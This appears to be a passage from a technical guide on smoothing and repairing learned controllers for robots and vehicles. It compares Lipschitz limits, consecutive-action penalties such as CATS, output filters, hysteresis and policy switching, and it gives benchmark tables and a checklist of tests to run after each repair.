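If the task doesn't require the change, the usual remedy is to train the controller to be smoother, for example by limiting its Lipschitz constant. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate expert controllers and penalised them when the product of their layer norms exceeded a chosen limit. They then added small errors to the observations, including errors chosen to do as much damage as possible.

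| Task (limit) | Ordinary, no errors | Limited, no errors | Ordinary, worst errors | Limited, worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (50) | 3,340 | 3,330 | 889 | 1,094 |
| Walker2D (30) | 4,378 | 4,370 | 1,394 | 2,268 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,399 | 5,313 | 2,348 | 3,548 |
| CartPole (10) | 483 | 473 | 186 | 207 |

Without errors, the limit reduced the average reward by at most about 2 per cent. Wu and colleagues warn that too low a limit reduces performance even when the observations are accurate. A limit can rule out abrupt changes only if it is set to match δ and J. With a Lipschitz constant of 30, an action can still change by up to 0.9 when the inputs change by 0.03.

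Global limits can worsen performance because they restrict the controller in every direction, including those in which it needs to react quickly. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) likewise says that smoothing across the whole state space makes a policy less expressive. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise only the difference between the actions at consecutive states. Their method, CATS, increases this penalty steadily from zero during training, so that the controller first learns the task and then becomes smoother.

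The next table compares CATS with several other methods on a walking robot trained with PPO. The oscillation score measures high-frequency movement in the actions, and lower is better. In the last column, each observation contains random errors of up to half its normal standard deviation.

| Method | Return | Oscillation | Return with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,510 | 1.68 | 1,652 |
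| CAPS (consecutive and nearby states) | 3,626 | 0.51 | 2,398 |
| L2C2 (nearby states) | 3,342 | 1.74 | 1,554 |
| ASAP (predicted actions) | 3,754 | 0.49 | 2,079 |
| LipsNet++ (Lipschitz penalty) | 2,344 | 0.99 | 2,109 |
| CATS | 4,071 | 0.41 | 2,427 |

In tests by Ahn and colleagues, CATS reduced the oscillation score by 63 per cent on average across all tasks. The smoothing methods added between 20 and 84 per cent to training time, and CATS added the least. The differences in return are less certain, because the confidence intervals are several hundred points wide. The researchers tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but took the settings for the other methods from earlier work, which may favour CATS.

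Penalising differences between consecutive actions hardly affects an abrupt change that the system rarely crosses. Under the steering network, a car that starts 2 cm to the right of the centre steers right at every step, so its penalty is zero, although the ramp is only a centimetre away. The car that chatters around the centre of the empty road incurs a penalty at every step. This kind of smoothing therefore works well against chattering and tends to preserve a necessary choice between left and right, but a controller trained this way can still fail the δ and J check.

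Another option is to retrain the controller with more starting states near the change. This can correct a mistake caused by too little data. If the task requires an abrupt change, retraining can only narrow the band of bad starting states.

### Filters, hysteresis and deliberate switching

A filter on the output needs no retraining, but it delays every action. With the filter that keeps 80 per cent of the previous command, a car that starts just left of the centre with its wheels straight moves 23 cm sideways in five steps, compared with 50 cm without the filter. If the 0.6 m wide obstacle is five steps away, the car avoids it only without the filter.

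Hysteresis keeps the jump but stops the controller from crossing it repeatedly. The controller stores the action it chose and switches only when the measured state is well past the boundary. For example, a car that has begun to steer left could continue until its measured position is more than 6 cm to the right of the centre, and a car that has begun to steer right could do the reverse.

De Priester and colleagues build this into a trained controller. They find the states where its behaviour divides, split the state space there, and extend each part across the boundary so that they overlap. Then they retrain one policy for each part and switch policies only when the system leaves the current part. With the same noise as before, the vehicle that had crashed passed the obstacle, and the point on the circle reached its target. They expect the second round of training to be no more demanding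 than the first, because it starts from the trained controller and neither policy has to learn the jump.

They require the overlap to be wider than the noise. But if the sensor can err by e in either direction, the overlap has to be wider than 2e, because a car at the centre may appear to be e to the left at one step and e to the right at the next. The 12 cm overlap in the example is therefore enough for errors of up to 5 cm.

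Engineers also design such switching by hand. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) uses hysteresis to switch between a controller that avoids the obstacle and one that drives to the target, and guarantees both safety and arrival. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) cautions that proving robustness is difficult for such controllers.

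A mixture policy learns where to switch during training. Zou and colleagues limit how steeply each candidate action can change, so that the jump comes from the selection step rather than a steep ramp within one candidate. Their policy's return was not measurably lower than that of the better continuous policy. However, it selects an action from the current state alone, so noise near the boundary could make it alternate between left and right, as happened with the vehicle that crashed. Adding hysteresis to the selection step would address this.

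### What to check after a repair

Each remedy can introduce a new fault, so the tester has to repeat part of the check.

| Remedy | Best suited to | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz limit | A change the task doesn't need | The final network's constant, since a training penalty doesn't enforce the limit; outcomes from starts between the two sides |
| Penalty on consecutive actions | Chattering | The δ and J condition over the whole domain |
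| Retraining near the change | A mistake caused by too little data | The whole domain, because new weights can change the action anywhere |
| Output filter | Small, rapid oscillations | The complete program, with the previous command as an input; whether the system still reacts in time |
| Hysteresis | A necessary jump with noisy sensors | Each policy throughout its part, including the overlap; the width of the overlap against the sensor error |
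| Explicit switching or a mixture policy | A task with two or more separate solutions | The size of the jump at each switch; behaviour near it with noise and delay |

After any of these repairs, the tester should rerun the original pair of inputs through the complete program and simulate runs from several starting points between them. If the jump is intentional, the δ and J check will still flag it. The tester can record the flagged boxes as an accepted exception, with the evidence that the system is safe there, and treat a flag anywhere else as a new finding.
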